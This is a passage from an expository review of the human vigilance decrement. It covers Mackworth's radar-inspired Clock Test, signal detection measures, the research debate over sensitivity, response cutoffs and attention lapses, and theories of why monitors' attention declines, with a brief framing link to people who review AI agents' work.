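# Vigilance decrement when humans monitor highly reliable systems

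## What did the radar watch studies find?

Vigilance, in psychology, is the ability to stay alert for a particular event over a long period. The longer people spend on a monitoring task, the fewer events they detect or the more slowly they respond, and psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a literature review for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, lists industrial inspection, air traffic control, nuclear power plants, baggage screening and the monitoring of hospital equipment among the fields that depend on sustained attention.

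Automation has created more of these jobs. In 1970, Sheridan described the change as a move from active control to supervisory control, in which the machine does the work and the person watches dials and screens for signs of malfunction. If the machine is highly reliable, meaning nearly all of its actions are correct, the person may watch for hours before there is anything to report. People who review the work of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, are in much the same position.

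Researchers have found that people detect fewer signals as a watch goes on, miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, and check a machine less when it seldom fails. These findings come from different experiments and have different causes, though discussions of human oversight often treat them as one. The research behind the oldest finding began with a military problem.

### The problem over the Bay of Biscay

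During the Second World War, British aircraft patrolled the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. On each aircraft, an operator watched a radar screen through a long flight, looking for the small blip that marked a submarine. The operators had extensive training and an obvious motive to do well. But according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in the National Research Council's book *Workload Transition*, they missed blips more often as the watch went on, leaving those submarines free to attack Allied shipping.

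The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* dates the commission to 1943. The practical question was how long an operator's shift should be. People often do a job badly because they don't know how to do it or don't care, but neither seemed true of these crews. Patrol records could not explain the problem either, because nobody on board could count the submarines an operator had missed. Mackworth needed a task in which he knew exactly when each signal had appeared.

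### Mackworth's Clock Test

He built a simplified substitute for the radar screen. The participant sat in front of a clock face with no numbers, scale marks or other reference points. Every second, a single black pointer jumped 0.3 inches along the circumference. Occasionally it jumped 0.6 inches. This double jump was the signal, and the participant had to press a key on seeing it. The watch lasted two hours.

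Sources disagree on how often the double jump came. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives twelve signals in 20 minutes. Millisecond's *Mackworth Clock Vigilance Test* (2011), a computer version of the task, uses twelve in each 30-minute round. The half-hour figure fits better with PsyToolkit, a library of psychological tests, which describes signals as just over half a percent of the pointer's movements. A pointer that moves every second makes 1,800 movements in half an hour, and twelve is 0.67 percent of that. Both counts would be right if all twelve signals came within 20 minutes of each half-hour and none in the other ten. On any of these readings, more than 98 percent of movements called for no response.

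*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy dropped by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes and then declined more gradually for the rest of the two hours. See describes the same pattern of a sharp early fall and a slow decline. Shalev calls the early drop drastic, which is a strong word for a loss of about a tenth, though missing a tenth of the submarines in the Bay of Biscay was serious. Mackworth found a decline with sounds as well as with the clock, so tired eyes alone could not explain it.

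He also had some participants work for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break in between. Performance recovered fully after the break. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, reports that a telephone call in mid-watch or feedback on performance could also reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

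In Shalev's account of the telephone condition, participants watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone, and the waiting itself made them worse overall. After an hour, they received one call encouraging them to try harder, and detections rose sharply. Any call would break the monotony, so a single call with a single message cannot separate the effect of the words from the effect of the interruption, and the result does not refute the claim that urging people did nothing. Another of Mackworth's conditions favours the interruption as the explanation. He gave participants a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, and told them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals. With a reason to be alert but no call to interrupt the watch, they did no better.

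### How large is the decline?

Many laboratories replicated the finding with other displays, including flashes of light, oscillating pointers, and lamps that failed to light in sequence. Reviews now commonly state that the decline is complete within 20 to 35 minutes and that at least half of it happens in the first 15. Warren Teichner derived these figures by pooling the published experiments, so their reliability depends on how he combined them.

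Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, gathered 37 studies in which people watched for a simple visual signal. None fully met his standards, and most left out important details of the experiment, so he relaxed his criteria. When he plotted all the results against time on watch, he found almost no pattern. A pattern appeared when he grouped the studies by how well people detected the signal near the start. He drew a curve through each group by eye and smoothed the curves into one family. On the smoothed curves, the average loss in detection was 10 percent, with half of the loss occurring within 15 minutes and almost all of it within 35.

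Few studies had measured detection before the watch began, so Teichner used the best result from the first 30 minutes as the starting level. This would exaggerate the decline, because a best result is partly luck and later results will tend to be lower even if vigilance has not changed. But many experimenters reported only averages over 10, 20 or 30 minutes. These would understate the decline because, as Teichner pointed out, they hide the part of the watch in which performance changes fastest.

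Losses varied widely around the average, and about half the studies showed losses of under 10 percent. *The vigilance decrement* reproduces three early curves from different laboratories. In one, detections fell from roughly 85 percent to 75, while in the other two they fell from around 70 percent to slightly above 50. All three tasks had about 30 signals an hour, so the signal rate does not explain the difference. Teichner noticed that the largest losses came from tasks that kept the eyes busy, such as following a moving clock hand, and he attributed the extra loss to visual fatigue. Mackworth's clock task was one of these. But Mackworth and others also found a decline with sounds, which suggests that eye fatigue contributes to the vigilance decrement but does not fully explain it.

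In some people, the decline appears as slower responses. In a study by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, 26 men and 26 women watched a simulated air traffic control radar for two hours, with ten signals in each half-hour. They took significantly longer to detect the signals as the session went on, with no difference between men and women. Faster responses seem to go with better detection. In a 1958 experiment that *The vigilance decrement* describes, Jenkins had people watch a clock for double steps while pressing a button at occasional flashes of light. When they answered the flashes quickly, they were also best at catching double steps and avoiding false reports.

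### What makes a task a vigilance task

Mackworth modelled his clock on the work of a radar operator, and later researchers used its main features to define the field. The watch is long and unbroken, usually lasting at least half an hour. Signals are rare and come without warning. They are weak, but anyone alerted to them can see them clearly, so a miss is not a failure of eyesight. As See notes, nothing the monitor does makes a signal more or less likely. Driving and flying by hand are different because the person's actions shape what happens next. The display also sets the pace, with the pointer moving every second whether or not the participant is ready. In the ordinary version of the task, participants get little or no feedback, so someone who misses a double jump has no way to find out.

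In experiments, changing any of these features affects performance. People detect more signals when the signals are strong, last longer (up to about four seconds) or come at regular intervals. They generally perform more steadily when listening than when watching, partly because it is easier to look away from a screen than to turn away from a sound. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, reports that the decline among wartime radar operators was greatest when signals were brief, faint, improbable and simple.

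Performance depends on the non-signals as well as the signals. The event rate is the number of items of both kinds that a monitor must judge each minute. In the Clock Test it was 60. Other experiments have compared slow rates of around 5 a minute with faster ones of around 30, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people are slower and less accurate at the faster rates and tend to decline more steeply. Regular timing helps somewhat, because a person who knows that the next item is two seconds away can rest until it comes. Performance got worse when Scerbo and colleagues removed these short rests by making the timing irregular.

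### Hits, misses and the response cutoff

Counting detections alone doesn't measure how well someone monitors. A person who presses the key at every movement of the pointer will catch every double jump, but will also raise a false alarm at every ordinary movement. Psychologists therefore describe monitoring with terms from signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people decide whether a faint or ambiguous signal is present.

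Suppose a monitor judges 1,000 items, of which 50 are signals and 950 are not. The prevalence, or share of items that are signals, is 5 percent. The monitor reports 59 items, of which 40 are signals (hits) and 19 are not (false alarms). The unreported items are 10 signals (misses) and 931 non-signals (correct rejections). The hit rate is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent, and the false-alarm rate is 19 out of 950, or 2 percent.

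Now suppose that the same monitor, on another day, catches only 32 of the 50 signals. According to the theory, the monitor's sensitivity could have fallen, or their response cutoff could have risen. The theory assumes that every item, signal or not, produces some amount of evidence in the monitor's mind. Signals produce more on average, but the two ranges overlap, so the monitor cannot always be sure which items are signals. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The higher it is, the better the monitor can tell signals from non-signals. The response cutoff, also called the criterion or response bias, is the amount of evidence the monitor requires before reporting a signal. A monitor can raise or lower the cutoff without any change in sensitivity.

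If the evidence follows a normal curve of equal width for signals and non-signals, sensitivity can be worked out from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the value below which that proportion of a standard normal distribution falls. For the first day, this gives 0.84 − (−2.05), or about 2.9. The table compares that day with two versions of the bad day.

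| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 40 | 10 | 19 | 931 | 2.9 |
| Bad day, stricter cutoff | 32 | 18 | 5 | 945 | 2.9 |
| Bad day, lower sensitivity | 32 | 18 | 19 | 931 | 2.4 |

The two versions of the bad day differ only in false alarms, since the monitor misses 18 signals in both. With a stricter cutoff, the monitor sees as well as before but doesn't report doubtful signals, so hits and false alarms both fall. Lower sensitivity reduces hits without any drop in false alarms. Researchers have argued since the early 1960s over which of these happens during a watch, or whether the monitor stops paying attention for part of it.

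A strict cutoff is not always a mistake. The theory includes a rule for where an ideal observer would put it, which Gawron gives in terms of β, the ratio of two likelihoods: how likely the evidence would be if a signal were present, and how likely if it were not. The observer should report a signal when that ratio exceeds

best β = [P(N) ÷ P(S)] × [V(CR) + C(FA)] ÷ [V(H) + C(M)]

P(N) and P(S) are the probabilities of a non-signal and a signal, V(CR) and V(H) are the values of a correct rejection and a hit, and C(FA) and C(M) are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. If the two sums of values and costs are equal, the best cutoff for the monitor above is 950 ÷ 50, or 19. The monitor should then report an item when the evidence is more than 19 times as likely with a signal present as with none. Because non-signals are 19 times as common as signals, an item at that cutoff is as likely to be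 a signal as not. A high cost for misses lowers the cutoff. Missing a submarine is far worse than checking an empty patch of sea, so a radar operator should report on much weaker evidence than the rarity of submarines alone would suggest.

### Three findings that are easy to confuse

These terms let us distinguish the findings at the start of this section. The vigilance decrement means that the same person, on the same task, detects fewer signals or responds more slowly late in the watch than early in it. The prevalence effect means that people miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, regardless of how long they have been watching. Automation complacency means that people monitor a machine doing the work less than some stated standard requires, so they miss its failures or notice them late.

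In an imaginary tile factory, an inspector watches tiles go by for two hours, and 5 percent of them are cracked. She catches 90 percent of the cracked tiles in the first half-hour and 70 percent in the last. This decline is a vigilance decrement. Rarity cannot explain it, because cracked tiles are equally common throughout, and neither can trust in automation, because there is no sorting machine.

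A second inspector works in ten-minute sessions, too short for him to tire. He misses one crack in twenty when half the tiles are cracked, and three in ten when only one tile in a hundred is. The higher miss rate is constant from the first minute to the last, so this is a prevalence effect without any decline.

A third inspector supervises a tile-sorting machine and is told to examine every tile it passes. She does so while the machine lets through one cracked tile in 20. After engineers improve it to one in 1,000, she examines only one tile in five. Both early and late in her shift, she finds every crack in the tiles she examines and misses cracks only in the tiles she skips. Measured against her instructions, skipping tiles is complacency.

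Real experiments also separate the findings, though less neatly. In Mackworth's Clock Test, the pointer's double jumps were as rare in the first half-hour as in the last, so the fall in detections was an effect of time. Because the signals were rare throughout, the experiment cannot show how much their rarity lowered performance across the whole watch. It also cannot show the effect of trust in machines, because no machine was doing the detecting. In the 1960s, Adams and his colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern. Their participants monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours and missed a good many signals, but their detection rate showed little or no decline.

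Ordinary monitoring jobs tend to mix all three causes, because a reliable system makes few errors, gives people reason to trust it and must be watched for a whole shift. The total number of errors missed during a shift is not enough to separate the causes. An investigator also needs to know when each miss happened, how common errors were at the time, and whether the person had looked at the item.

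## When detections fall, is the monitor seeing less, reporting less or not attending?

We cannot tell from Mackworth's count of hits whether people became less sensitive during the watch, adopted a stricter cutoff for reporting or stopped attending. The difference matters in practice because a supervisor could ask a monitor about doubtful cases they noticed but did not report, whereas a monitor who was not attending would have no evidence to give.

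### What each change does to hits and false alarms

A hypothetical monitor judges 100 signals and 1,000 non-signals in the first half-hour of a watch, and the same numbers in the last half-hour. In the first, she reports 90 of the signals and mistakenly reports 50 of the non-signals. In the last, she reports only 72 of the signals. The number of false alarms she makes in that half-hour depends on whether she is seeing less, reporting less or not attending.

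| | Hits (of 100) | False alarms (of 1,000) | d′ from the totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of watch | 90 | 50 | 2.9 |
| End, lower sensitivity | 72 | 50 | 2.2 |
| End, stricter cutoff | 72 | 10 | 2.9 |
| End, lapses a fifth of the time | 72 | 40 | 2.3 |

A stricter cutoff reduces both hits and false alarms. Lower sensitivity reduces hits without reducing false alarms, which can even rise if the monitor's impressions of both signals and non-signals have become more erratic.

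In the last row, she ignores the display for a fifth of the time and reports nothing during those periods, so her hits and false alarms both fall by a fifth. When she is attending, her d′ is still 2.9. But an investigator who calculates d′ from the totals gets 2.3, and could easily conclude that she had become worse at recognising signals.

Jerison and Pickett suggested in 1963 that lapses of attention might explain the vigilance decrement. They thought researchers should study the monitor's decisions about whether to attend to the display. Attending to a visual display includes turning the head and eyes towards it and focusing. Because detections of sounds also decline, they allowed that attention could wander without the eyes moving. Most researchers at the time, however, were arguing about sensitivity and the cutoff.

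### The disagreement of 1963

Researchers had mostly ignored false alarms or treated them as guesses by people who saw no signal, and they lowered the hit rate to allow for lucky guesses. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent challenged this at a symposium in 1961. *The vigilance decrement* recounts that he and Margaret Gregory had asked people how confident they were in their reports. The answers were consistent with a cutoff that rose during the watch, but not with guessing.

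Another participant at the symposium had found that practice raised hits and lowered false alarms, and supposed that Broadbent would attribute this to a stricter cutoff. Broadbent explained that practice must have improved sensitivity, because a stricter cutoff would have lowered hits as well as false alarms.

In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory published experiments using both sounds and lights, and concluded that time on watch made people more cautious without making them less sensitive. But their participants' hits had not fallen, so they had found a plausible cause of the vigilance decrement without observing the decrement itself.

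In the same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor reached the opposite conclusion. Their signal was a brief pause in a clock hand that otherwise moved continuously. Most versions of the task produced plenty of false alarms, so they could estimate sensitivity reasonably well. They found that it fell, even in a forced-choice version, where people must choose between alternatives and reluctance to report cannot lower the score.

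Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965. A light flashed every 3.5 seconds, and the signal was a slightly brighter flash. After each flash, participants answered yes or no and said whether they were sure. Sensitivity still showed no sign of falling. Broadbent and Gregory suggested that it might fall only in tasks that required difficult adjustments of the senses. *The vigilance decrement* considers this explanation of the conflict very unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor had found a loss at every level of difficulty they tried, with d′ ranging from 3.0 to 1.0. Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of that range.

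Pace was a more promising explanation. Mackworth and Taylor's participants responded about every five seconds, while those in Broadbent and Gregory's first study responded about once a minute or less. Jane Mackworth tested this in 1965 with a series of flashes in which the brighter ones were signals. Sensitivity fell when the ordinary flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. In 1968, she compared her continuous clock with Norman Mackworth's jumping one, and sensitivity fell only on the continuous clock. If that result is right, people taking the original Clock Test could tell a double jump from a single one as well at the end as at the start, and they missed signals mostly because of caution or inattention.

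Pace could not be the whole explanation either. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people rows of six disks at a fast rate, 30 a minute. A signal was a row with one slightly larger disk. Sensitivity held steady over the session, averaged across conditions in which 2 to 36 percent of rows were signals. The cutoff rose slightly, and more so when signals were rarer.

### Fast events, memory and signals that stay

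In 1971, Broadbent summarised the evidence in three rules. When events come quickly, sensitivity falls with time on task. When events come slowly and the signals are brief, sensitivity stays steady but people become more reluctant to report signals. When the signal does not disappear, detections do not decline.

The rule about persisting signals is important for equipment design. A person who looks away during a brief blip misses it, but can still notice a warning light a minute later if it stays on. They may notice it late, and a count of detections would not show the delay. So the rule shows that a lapse is less likely to end in a miss when signals persist, not that attention holds up better.

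Raja Parasuraman, first with Davies and then alone in 1979, looked for the tasks in which sensitivity fell. He classified tasks by their pace, the sense used, the number of sources and the kind of comparison the monitor has to make. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the judgement is displayed at once, as in Baddeley and Colquhoun's rows of disks. In a successive task, the monitor must compare each item with a standard held in memory. Sensitivity had fallen only in tasks that were both successive and fast (at least 24 events a minute), and not in all of those.

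He then tested the pattern with sounds. In the simultaneous task, people heard bursts of noise and listened for a tone hidden in some of them. In the successive task, they heard the tone alone and had to notice when it was slightly louder than usual. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute for three 15-minute blocks, and people rated their confidence after each sound. Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and pace, as they would if everyone became more cautious about reporting a signal. Sensitivity fell only in the fast successive task.

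The two tasks differed in more than memory, since only the simultaneous one required people to pick a signal out of noise. Parasuraman therefore ran a second experiment with pairs of flashing lights. Sensitivity fell when both lights dimmed slightly and people had to remember the usual brightness, but it held when only one dimmed and they could compare it with the other. *The vigilance decrement* still questions whether memory is the critical difference. A slightly louder tone closely resembles an ordinary one, and the brain may respond less to a sound it has heard hundreds of times.

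By the late 1970s, most researchers thought a loss of sensitivity was the exception. In 1977, John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 new applications of it. He concluded that a stricter cutoff nearly always explained part of the fall in hits and often explained all of it. Statistically significant falls in d′ were about 20 percent.

In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, containing 138 experimental conditions, and found that sensitivity had fallen in the vast majority, far more often than Parasuraman's scheme had predicted. The mean loss was 0.73 and the median was 0.55. Each loss is the drop in sensitivity from the first period to the last, divided by a measure of how inconsistently people changed over time, so these figures are not points of d′. That measure leaves out stable differences between people, so the losses tend to look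 larger than they would on a more conventional scale. A few very large losses, including one near 5, also pulled the mean above the median.

Pace and the type of comparison still mattered. See and colleagues also distinguished sensory tasks, in which people judge a physical property such as brightness, from cognitive tasks, in which they judge letters, digits or other symbols. For successive sensory tasks, the predicted loss rose from near zero at 5 events a minute to about 1.0 at 60. For simultaneous cognitive tasks, it rose to about 0.5. For simultaneous sensory and successive cognitive tasks, it shrank a little as the pace increased.

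### Too few false alarms

All these estimates depend on false alarms, and people in vigilance tasks make very few. Harry Jerison later recalled discussing the problem with the psychologist Donald Norman, who thought experimenters should change the task so that people made more. Jerison disagreed. He thought the shortage might mean that signal detection theory was not the right theory of vigilance, and that forcing people to make false alarms could remove what researchers wanted to study.

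Thomson, Besner and Smilek renewed the argument in 2016, pointing out that a stricter cutoff should reduce both hits and false alarms, but false alarms cannot fall below zero. If people make almost no false alarms at the start, an experimenter will see only hits fall, which is the pattern expected from a loss of sensitivity.

Suppose a monitor has a constant d′ of 4.5 and sees 20 signals and 200 non-signals in each half of a watch. In the first half she catches 19 signals, and her expected false-alarm rate is about 0.2 percent, or less than half a false alarm in 200 non-signals. In the second half she becomes stricter and catches 16, and her expected false-alarm rate falls to about 0.01 percent. The experimenter will probably count zero false alarms in both halves, miss this fall, and conclude that the monitor has become less sensitive. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) describes this as a major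 limitation of current vigilance research.

Thomson and colleagues designed an experiment to show the problem. People watched a stream of words for 12 minutes and responded to any four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named ordinary objects. For a second group, some named animals without four legs, and these lures were as common as the signals. Sensitivity calculated from all the responses fell in both groups. When Thomson and colleagues compared only the signals with the lures, which people sometimes reported by mistake, the cutoff still rose but sensitivity no longer fell.

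Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues replied in 2017 in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*. They accepted that a shortage of false alarms is a real limitation, but pointed out that it distorts estimates of both the cutoff and sensitivity, so it is not grounds for rejecting one explanation in favour of the other. They also objected that the lures created a third kind of item, whereas signal detection theory in its usual form describes two. A person might use one cutoff to separate objects from animals and another to separate four-legged animals from the rest, in which case a single d′ for signals and lures leaves out part of the decision. They also noted that participants did the task online and could have been anywhere, with anyone.

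Fraulini and colleagues were right that the distortion affects both measures, but this leaves open whether sensitivity declines. The 1995 meta-analysis, which they cite as strong evidence, does not settle the question either, because pooling its 138 conditions would not remove the error if many of them had the same shortage of false alarms. Fraulini and colleagues' objection to online testing now looks weaker, because the same five researchers later tried the task in a laboratory. *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2019) reports a partial replication with 130 people.

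Other evidence supports Thomson and colleagues' general point. Luna and colleagues found a clear fall in sensitivity in a large data set, but only among people whose false-alarm rates began close to zero. They measured sensitivity with A′, an alternative to d′. In simulations, McCarley and colleagues found that A′ drops whenever the cutoff moves away from neutral, even if true sensitivity stays the same.

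A newer experiment avoids some of these difficulties by requiring an answer to every item. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) showed people a continuous stream of images. Nine in ten lasted 1.64 seconds and the rest 2.04 seconds, and people had to call each one short or long. Someone who judged a long image to be short would press the key for "short", while someone who was not attending might press nothing. Over successive blocks of about five minutes, people reported "long" less often, both correctly and mistakenly. Their cutoff for calling an image long rose, and their sensitivity (d′) did not change significantly. They also left more images unanswered, but this did not account for the change in the cutoff.

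### Psychometric curves

Researchers who use the standard measures still find losses. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people who received no feedback during an 18-minute task showed a large fall in d′ (1.09 standard deviations). But lapses alone can lower d′, as the table of invented results showed. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley point out that two numbers, a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, cannot determine all four of sensitivity, the cutoff, the rate of lapses and the rate of guessing during lapses.

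To get the missing information, the experimenter varies the signal from very weak to unmistakable and plots how often people report it at each strength. This psychometric curve is normally S-shaped. If people become stricter, the whole curve moves to the right because they need a stronger signal to report it. If sensitivity falls, the slope becomes shallower because people make more mistakes with items near the cutoff.

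Lapses affect the ends of the curve. Someone who is paying attention will almost never miss an unmistakable signal, so if people miss one in ten of those, the likely reason is that they were not attending. This brings down the upper limit of the curve. The lower limit shows how often people report a signal when there is plainly nothing to report, which they may do by guessing during a lapse. The formula that Gyles, Yamani and McCarley use combines these effects:

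P(report) = (1 − λ) × Φ((x − k) ÷ τ) + λ × g

x is the strength of the item and k is the cutoff. τ is the random error in the person's judgement, so a larger τ means lower sensitivity. Φ converts the result into a proportion of the normal curve. λ is the share of items that fall in a lapse, and g is the chance of guessing "signal" during one. If λ is 10 percent and g is 20 percent, the curve levels off at 92 percent for the strongest signals and at 2 percent for the weakest items.

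McCarley and Yamani used this approach in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), with 99 young adults. A conference presentation of the work, *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement* (2020), describes a 20-minute watch in which people judged whether the gap between two dots was wider than a set distance. The researchers compared the first four minutes with the last four. Each person saw too few signals in four minutes to produce a reliable curve, so they used a statistical model that estimates everyone's curves together. By the last four minutes, people had changed in all three ways, becoming stricter, less sensitive and more prone to lapses.

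Later studies confirmed the stricter cutoff and the lapses, but found a loss of sensitivity less consistently. In *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, Gyles and colleagues (2021) describe an online replication with 129 people. They found decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of a stricter cutoff, but only "anecdotal" evidence of lower sensitivity, the weakest label on the scale they used. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports a later replication that was preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to a plan in advance. The cutoff and lapses again accounted for most of the decline.

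A separate group reanalysed Luna and colleagues' data from 553 people who had done a different task, in which they had to notice when an arrow appeared slightly above or below its usual place. The older A′ measure had shown a highly significant fall in sensitivity. With an analysis that allowed for lapses, *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms* reports clear changes in the cutoff and in lapses but none in sensitivity, so the apparent loss became evidence of lapses.

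The group's explanation for McCarley and Yamani's different result was that judging the gap between two dots requires remembering the set distance. If people's memory of that distance became less accurate during the watch, they would make more mistakes even though they saw the dots as clearly as before. This is close to Parasuraman's idea that sensitivity falls when people must compare items with a remembered standard.

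McCarley and colleagues returned to the gap task with 356 people in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (2026). They added moving visual noise and presented 40 items a minute to encourage a loss of sensitivity, but found decisive evidence against one. People became stricter about reporting a signal, lapsed more often and were less inclined to guess "signal" during a lapse. They also reanalysed an earlier study in which sensitivity had seemed to fall, and concluded that the apparent loss came from fitting the wrong model. That study appears to be McCarley and Yamani's experiment, the only one of these curve studies to report a clear loss. If so, the best evidence of this kind for declining sensitivity no longer holds, and no special explanation based on memory is needed.

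These experiments are strong evidence that a stricter cutoff and more frequent lapses cause most of the decline in short watches, but they do not rule out a loss of sensitivity under some conditions. Most of the experiments come from one group of collaborators using similar displays, and some used signals that were much more common than those in the Clock Test. In *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* (2023), for example, a fifth of the items were signals. *The vigilance decrement* recommends repeating Parasuraman's and See's comparisons of different tasks with measures that avoid the false-alarm problem. Until researchers do this, it remains possible that sensitivity falls in long, fast tasks that place heavy demands on memory.

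### Judging numbers and meaning

In nearly all these studies, people had to notice a small physical difference. Many people who monitor systems read numbers or text that they can see clearly, and have to decide what the information means. If detections decline just as much in these tasks, the cause is probably attention or decision-making. If they decline less, the limits of sight and hearing may explain much of the ordinary vigilance decrement.

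Early results were contradictory. In 1984, Warm and colleagues showed people pairs of digits and asked them to report pairs that differed by no more than one. Detections fell over time. When the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14, detections rose. In 1987, Loeb and colleagues could not reproduce the rise in another complex task. Several other experiments found little or no change, but in a 2019 study by Claypoole, Dever and colleagues, the detection rate fell by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six.

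Gyles, Yamani and McCarley think that poorly chosen tasks explain some of this disagreement. It is clear whether 4 and 5 differ by one, so a person who gets it wrong has probably guessed or pressed a key by mistake. It makes little sense to attribute that error to weak evidence falling below a cutoff, and a fall in d′ on such a task may not be a real loss of sensitivity. Other tasks involved symbols but were difficult mainly because the symbols were hard to see. In one, people looked for lowercase letters in a stream of capitals, and the decline was greater when the letters were off to the side or surrounded by others.

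Their own experiment used numbers that were easy to read but hard to judge. Participants imagined they were cybersecurity officers watching activity on four servers, and saw a new column of four three-digit numbers every 1.5 seconds. The numbers came from a distribution with a mean of 490 on normal trials and 510 on malicious trials. The standard deviation was 20 in both cases, so a single number was weak evidence. A person who used only one of the four numbers could reach a d′ of at most 1.0, while averaging all four raised the maximum to 2.0.

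Gyles, Yamani and McCarley recruited 200 people online to press the space bar when they detected malicious activity and do nothing otherwise. Participants were told that normal activity averaged below 500 and malicious activity above it. They practised with feedback, then worked for 12 minutes without it. A fifth of the trials were malicious. The researchers compared the first four minutes with the last four, using results from the 180 people who performed acceptably in every part of the task.

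The hit rate fell by only 1 percentage point and the false-alarm rate by 0.8, and both changes were small enough to be chance. Average response time was 819 milliseconds at the start and 816 at the end. But people seemed to be behaving differently. In the fitted model, lapses increased from about 5 to 7 percent of trials, and the chance of guessing "malicious" during a lapse fell from 70 to 56 percent. The random error in people's estimates of the average also fell, from 8.7 to 8.0, so they had become slightly more sensitive. They may have improved with practice, or started to take in more of the four numbers.

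Gyles, Yamani and McCarley calculated that the better estimates alone would have raised the hit rate by about 1 percentage point, while the changes in lapses and guessing alone would have lowered it by about 1.4 points. Both effects were small, and they partly cancelled out.

The cutoff stayed just below 500, the figure in the instructions, throughout the task, whereas in almost every sensory task it moves. Remembering a number is much easier than remembering how bright a flash has to be, and participants who knew the number did not have to work out a cutoff as they went along. This suggests that a clear written standard might keep a monitor from becoming stricter during a watch, although the experiment had no comparison group without one.

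The result may not apply to longer watches or rarer signals. Twelve minutes was long enough to produce a clear decline in the same researchers' sensory experiments, but it is short for a monitoring job. One trial in five was malicious, whereas at most one in ten was a signal in Warm and colleagues' experiments. Hits in several versions of their task fell by 10 points or more between the first 20 minutes and the second. In the experiment with the 35-point drop, at most one item in 50 was a signal.

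## Why does attention decline during a watch?

During a short watch, people become stricter about reporting signals, and their attention lapses more often. These changes may have different causes. Someone could become stricter by learning that signals are rare, but an explanation of lapses has to say why attention leaves the task. Psychologists have proposed that the task exhausts people, that it bores them, that they lose control over their thoughts, or that they stop finding it worth the effort.

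### Learning that signals are rare

James Deese argued in 1955 that people monitoring a system use what they have seen so far to keep estimating how likely the next signal is, and that their vigilance depends on this estimate. Craig's later reanalysis of 30 studies fits this idea. People began by overestimating how common signals were, then adjusted towards reporting them about as often as they occurred, which psychologists call probability matching.

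This adjustment alone can reduce detections. Suppose a monitor with a constant d′ of 2.9 judges 1,000 items, of which 50 are signals. If she expects 100 signals and reports 100 items, about 45 will be hits and 55 false alarms. Once she has learned the true rate and reports only 50 items, about 38 will be hits and 12 false alarms. Her hit rate drops from 90 percent to 76 percent. Without feedback, she may adjust too far, because she can count only the signals she notices, and every miss makes signals seem rarer than they are.

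If Deese was right, hits and false alarms should fall together, and someone who already knows the true rate should decline very little. Baddeley and Colquhoun found that the cutoff rose more when signals were rarer, which fits this account. But learning how rare signals are does not explain why people start to miss unmistakable ones, or why Mackworth's participants recovered fully after a half-hour break, which gave them no reason to think signals had become more common. Telling his participants to expect more signals did not help them, though instructions may influence people less than experience does.

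### Too much work or too little?

Joel Warm and colleagues argued that attention declines because looking continuously for a rare signal is hard work, which uses up a limited supply of mental resources that cannot refill while the watch continues. If they are right, harder tasks should produce steeper declines, and rest should reverse them. Psychologists had long thought that monitoring was easy but tedious, and that people missed signals because the job did not demand enough to keep them alert.

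In 1997, Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and colleagues proposed a new version of the underload explanation, in which repetition turns monitoring into a routine that people carry out "mindlessly", with their attention elsewhere. To encourage this, they reversed the usual task, so that people pressed a key for every ordinary item and did not press it for a signal. People who reported many absent-minded slips in daily life did worse on this task.

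Grier, Warm and colleagues compared the two kinds of task in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003). For 50 minutes, 64 students acted as inspectors in an electronics factory. Twenty parts a minute flashed onto a screen, each drawn as a large dot between two small ones. One part in 20 was damaged, with a small dot too far out. Half the students pressed a key for damaged parts and half for good parts, which should have made the second group more mindless.

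Detections fell in both groups, but fell further in the group doing the ordinary version. Both groups rated the workload as high, far above that of a simple card-sorting task, and reported more distress than the card sorters. By the end, they were also thinking more about how well they were doing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were working mindlessly.

The workload ratings are good evidence that monitoring feels hard, but not that any resource ran out. The students rated their workload only once, at the end, so the ratings cannot show whether effort rose or fell during the watch. With only 16 students in each group, the study could also easily have missed a modest difference between the groups. The students were less engaged than the card sorters, as an underload theory would predict. Staying with a dull task may itself be tiring. According to *Switching between a computer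 monitor and virtual reality*, people often find a task more effortful as it goes on, but in some experiments they report putting less effort into it.

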